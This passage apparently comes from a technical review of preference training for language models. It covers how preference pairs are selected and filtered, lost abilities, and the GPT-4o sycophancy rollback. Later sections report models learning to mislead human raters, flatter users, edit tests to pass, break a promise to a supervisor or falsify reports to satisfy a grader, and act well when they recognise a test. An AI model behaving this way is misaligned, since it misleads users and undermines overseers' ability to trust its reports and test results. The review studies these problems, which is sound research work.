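| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Current policy | 30 other models | Current policy |
| Pairs the rule looks for | Those on which an ensemble disagrees | Those with a large predicted quality gap | Those with a large gap in the policy's implied scores |
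| What the labels train | A reward model, which trains the policy | A policy, using DPO | A policy, using DPO |
| Judge | Reward model based on Gemini | LLM judge | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Main measure | Win rate, same judge | Benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, same judge, and benchmarks |

The answer pool probably explains part of the disagreement. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers of widely varying quality, so a good selection rule can find many large differences in quality. A single policy's answers to the same prompt are more alike. They are also already relevant to the policy's current mistakes, and Oh and colleagues favour this explanation for the success of random choice.

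The rule in the online DPO study can't tell one pair from another at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical and every implied score is 0. Later it picks pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence, and DPO gives those pairs little weight whenever the label agrees with the policy's ranking. The DeepMind ensemble doesn't have these problems, because it estimates uncertainty separately from the policy. The DeepMind team also tried online training without a reward model and got much worse results than with one.

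So the negative result counts against one selection rule that takes little compute in online DPO, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one. It doesn't refute the DeepMind result. But Ye and Benton also found that sample selection did no better than random choice in their work with expert critiques. None of the three experiments used human raters, whose time active selection is supposed to save.

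### Filtering data that already have labels

Another approach is to discard part of an existing dataset. This saves training time, but it saves labels only if the method for choosing what to discard doesn't need them.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs that a model finds hardest. They take a model that has already gone through DPO, compute its margin between the chosen and rejected answers in every labelled pair, and keep the 10% with the lowest margins. Their reasoning is that DPO gives such pairs the most weight. They then trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on the selected pairs, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

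| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The hardest pairs beat random ones in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 18%, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 1.9 points, so no single lead is convincing. Their consistency is mild evidence for the method.

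Training on a random 10% of the pairs came within 1.3 points of training on the full dataset in every comparison, and beat it in one. Most of the apparent efficiency of using 10% of the pairs therefore comes from a flat learning curve. The evidence for the method is stronger for reward models, where it beat random pairs by 1.3 to 4.0 points on the original RewardBench, though the full dataset still did better in three of the four comparisons.

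A filter can save labels if it chooses prompts before anyone judges the answers. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) have the policy write five answers to each prompt and a reward model predict the winner of every pair. They keep the prompts where these predictions vary most, because a prompt whose answers are all about equally good can produce only small updates. In four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, training on the top half of the prompts beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

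They also trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts with the dataset's original labels, and reached 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for all the prompts. The difference is about one standard error. The comparison also doesn't include a random 10% of the prompts, which might have done just as well. Guo and colleagues describe the original labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

The most thorough filtering effort is *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025). The team combined five public preference datasets and used a language model to label each prompt's subject, difficulty and quality. They used a separate reward model to check whether the chosen answer was better. In four of the datasets, the reward model disagreed with the recorded preference in 20% to 30% of pairs. They removed those pairs, along with poor prompts, duplicates and pairs whose chosen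 answer scored low.

The first version had 170,000 pairs. For the two main models, it slightly beat TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, on average, but it did worse on coding and following instructions. The team then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. For all eight models tested, it raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.5 points over TuluDPO.

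That consistency is impressive, but the team chose its additions after seeing where the first version fell short on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. UltraMix also draws on labels from five datasets, so its results support cleaning data rather than collecting fewer labels.

The two filters treat disputed labels in opposite ways. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by their margin, with negative values first, so they give priority to pairs where the model scores the rejected answer higher. Djuhera and colleagues discard pairs where their reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Such a pair may be a useful correction or a labelling mistake, and a model's score alone can't distinguish the two. A team could have people judge a few hundred disputed pairs again before choosing a filter.

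## Whether a higher preference score means a better model

A model's win rate can rise while the model becomes less useful to people, even when the team has collected plenty of feedback and chosen its comparison pairs well. The model may have lost abilities that the win rate doesn't measure, or its wrong answers may have become more convincing. It may also have learned to predict what its grader rewards, which helps other people only when the grader rewards what they want.

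### Abilities that the score doesn't cover

After feedback training, early versions of InstructGPT did worse than plain GPT-3 on some public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax. Training raises the score on one set of prompts, and an ability those prompts never use can fade without lowering the score. The KL penalty gives limited protection because it compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to the same prompts.

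Their remedy was the term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text. With it, the objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much predicting it counts. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary PPO. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 both with the term and without it, so a team that looked only at their choices would have had little reason to add it.

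Tests of newer open models suggest that the tax is avoidable. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives accuracy on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, before and after single stages of training. The last column gives the scores when the researchers multiplied the stage's change to the model's parameters by 1.5, a crude way to see what happens further along the same path:

| Model and stage | GSM8K | MATH-500 | With 1.5 times the change |
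|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 61% → 74% | 16% → 31% | 74% and 33% |
| Olmo chat model, checkable rewards | 71% → 70% | 36% → 32% | 68% and 32% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning on the base model | 73% → 72% | 44% → 46% | 74% and 46% |
| Tülu 3.1, GRPO | 82% → 89% | 41% → 51% | 79% and 42% |
| Zephyr, DPO | 37% → 37% | 7% → 4% | 23% and 4% |

With 200 problems, the standard error of a change is roughly 2 to 5 points. DPO clearly helped OLMo 2, and the small falls elsewhere could be due to chance. But the Olmo and Tülu recipes include mathematics problems, so mathematics is one of the abilities those models were least likely to lose. The last column shows that extending the update by half erased most or all of Tülu's gains and lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score by 14 points, so a harmless update can be close to a harmful one.

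Preference training can also destroy an ability if it goes on too long. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports results for the SFT version of the Olmo 3 7B chat model, trained on groups of eight answers and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. With a plain preference loss, average accuracy was 38.2% after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. A zero on all six sets suggests that the model had stopped writing usable answers rather than forgotten some mathematics. This failure may not show up in a DPO-type loss, which can keep falling while all the answers become improbable.

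Adding an SFT term for the good answers prevented the collapse:

| SFT term | β | Earlier checkpoint | After 1,139 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 38.2% (step 200) | 0.0% |
| Yes | 2 | 50.6% (step 500) | 46.5% |
| Yes | 5 | 50.7% (step 600) | 47.2% |
| Yes | 10 | 51.2% (step 600) | 50.4% |
| Yes | 15 | 51.1% (step 1,100) | 49.6% |

Accuracy still slipped after the earlier checkpoint, but by less at the higher values of β, which hold the policy closer to the reference model. This fits both the *Olmo 3* team's decision to limit the number of preference pairs and Oh and colleagues' finding that general accuracy can fall while win rates are very high. Testing an ability usually lets a team avoid such losses in it, but this doesn't protect the abilities the team never thought to test.

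### Approval without correctness

Raters who can't fully check an answer judge it partly by how convincing it is. Suppose they approve of 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then gets 60% approval. Feedback training rewards the model equally whether it reaches 72% by being right 70% of the time, or by staying right half the time and making its wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve of 54% of them.

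*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then had people judge the results. People accepted wrong answers as right more often after RLHF, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks.

The researchers then replaced the flawed reward with a perfect one, which the model earned only by answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, and its explanations often left people unsure. The researchers conclude that the flawed reward had taught the earlier models to exploit human weaknesses, and that the perfect one had fewer side effects.

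The second experiment also supports collecting human judgements. A correct answer isn't much use to a reader who can't tell whether to believe it. A team therefore needs approval ratings to measure whether an explanation convinces people, and an answer key to check whether the answer is correct.

Flattery is another way to win approval, and it works even when nobody is checking facts. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The update combined a training signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down with better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

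The update passed a trial with a small share of users, but this couldn't have been a very independent check, because the update had been trained partly on users' approval and the trial also measured approval. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers and how much people use the model. The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but the ones on behaviour weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery.

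The expert testers came closest to spotting the sycophancy, though some of them worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but it trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs up records how the user feels about a reply when it arrives. Someone who quits a job because the model encouraged it, and regrets it months later, is unlikely to go back and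 change the rating.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, but it committed to treating these faults and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. This applies even if the only evidence is an imperfect measure or a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It kept thumbs ratings as a signal, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

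Later measurements show that the problem persists in some models. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was much more likely to abandon correct answers after DPO. Direct evidence about commercial models is more limited. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that scores for a range of beneficial traits improved substantially from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). However, the traits cover more than avoiding flattery, and OpenAI designed both the test and the models.

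The same work suggests a way to address the problem seen in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mixture, and compared the result with models that had the same starting point and computing budget. The benefits extended well beyond the situations in the new data. If that holds up, the best defence against a signal that rewards flattery may be to add one that rewards honesty, rather than to remove user feedback.

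### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards will behave identically whenever the two agree. The grader may be a reward model, an LLM judge or a program that runs tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed those beliefs and watched what happened:

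1. They invented a world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the alternative. They also invented its mirror image, with the preferences swapped.
2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI system acting on it.
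3. The team trained one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the team counted how often each used double quotation marks.

If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the result is

gap = R(grader wants them, users don't) − R(users want them, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, but only if the two parties want different things. In early trials the documents described only one party, and models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please users.

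The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, their relative influence changed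 comparatively little. The grader's influence grew strongly on short Python problems and broken-promise tasks, but the trend was mixed on ordinary agentic coding.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In the new documents, one party wanted the task finished at all costs and the other wanted the model to admit failure. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete the task by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

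| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In log-odds, it grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The team also used this scale for coding style, because rates can't move much near 0% or 100%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint could therefore have scored very well on an honesty test that it treated as a graded exercise in honesty, and that score would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

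Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

These results don't show that ordinary preference training makes chatbots reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one reinforcement learning run, the tasks were mostly short programs, and the checkpoints weren't the finished o3. The graders in the documents scored code, whereas a preference-trained chatbot learns from a reward model that predicts people's preferences. But a reward model is still a grader, and a policy that can predict its scores has the same incentive.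 Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, but this would explain the trend only if it affected late checkpoints more than early ones.

In a post of 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding by comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may differ from o3's in some way that matters, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. The growth of reward-seeking is well supported for one run, but it is not yet known whether it occurs in others.

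### Does varied training make it worse?

Training on varied tasks is a common remedy for shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on one kind of task usually fails on another. Working out what the grader rewards may be an exception, since it can help on almost any graded task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to measure these pressures and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

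An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and gives a simple model of why. The model sorts the policy's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that use a task-specific skill. The kind that earns more reward becomes more common and improves with practice. Either kind could eventually earn full reward, so which one comes to dominate depends on where each starts and how quickly it improves.

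Suppose that practice in one environment improves reasoning about the grader in every other environment at half the rate, but improves task-specific skills elsewhere at only a twentieth of the rate. With a single environment, both improve at the same rate. With 21 environments, reasoning about the grader improves 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 times as fast as with one, and task-specific skills only 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 times as fast. With enough variety, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

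This conclusion assumes that reasoning about the grader gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the attempts that involve the grader, which is probably unrealistic, according to the post. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, so it may not be worth learning if the policy still needs the task-specific skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should strengthen useful general skills too, and the theory doesn't imply that a team should train on a narrow set of tasks.

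### What a team can still learn from the score

Preference scores are still useful despite these problems. People found InstructGPT more useful than GPT-3, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the true reward rose before it fell. A moderate rise in a preference score usually means a better model, at least when the answers still resemble those the judges have seen. The score becomes less reliable as optimization continues.

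Developers can also keep the score reliable for longer. Ye and Benton updated their graders on the policy's newer answers, while Goel and colleagues decided when to stop training by using a stronger model that played no part in it. Such a judge is less useful if it shares the grader's biases. Fresh prompts should come from people outside the project, since gains can be much smaller on another team's questions.

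The form of the reward also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation alone, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust. They also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. After three passes through the data, the auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The realism of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although realism wasn't rewarded separately.

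Separate tests of behaviour are most valuable when they can stop a release, which OpenAI committed to allowing after the GPT-4o case. But such tests work less well on a model that recognises them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems. A model with that habit might also behave well in a test of behaviour because good behaviour scores well there. Højmark and colleagues give an example from their attempts to measure reward-seeking. When the prompt stated that the grader and the user wanted different coding styles, GPT-5.5 treated the choice as a test and submitted the code that the user wanted.
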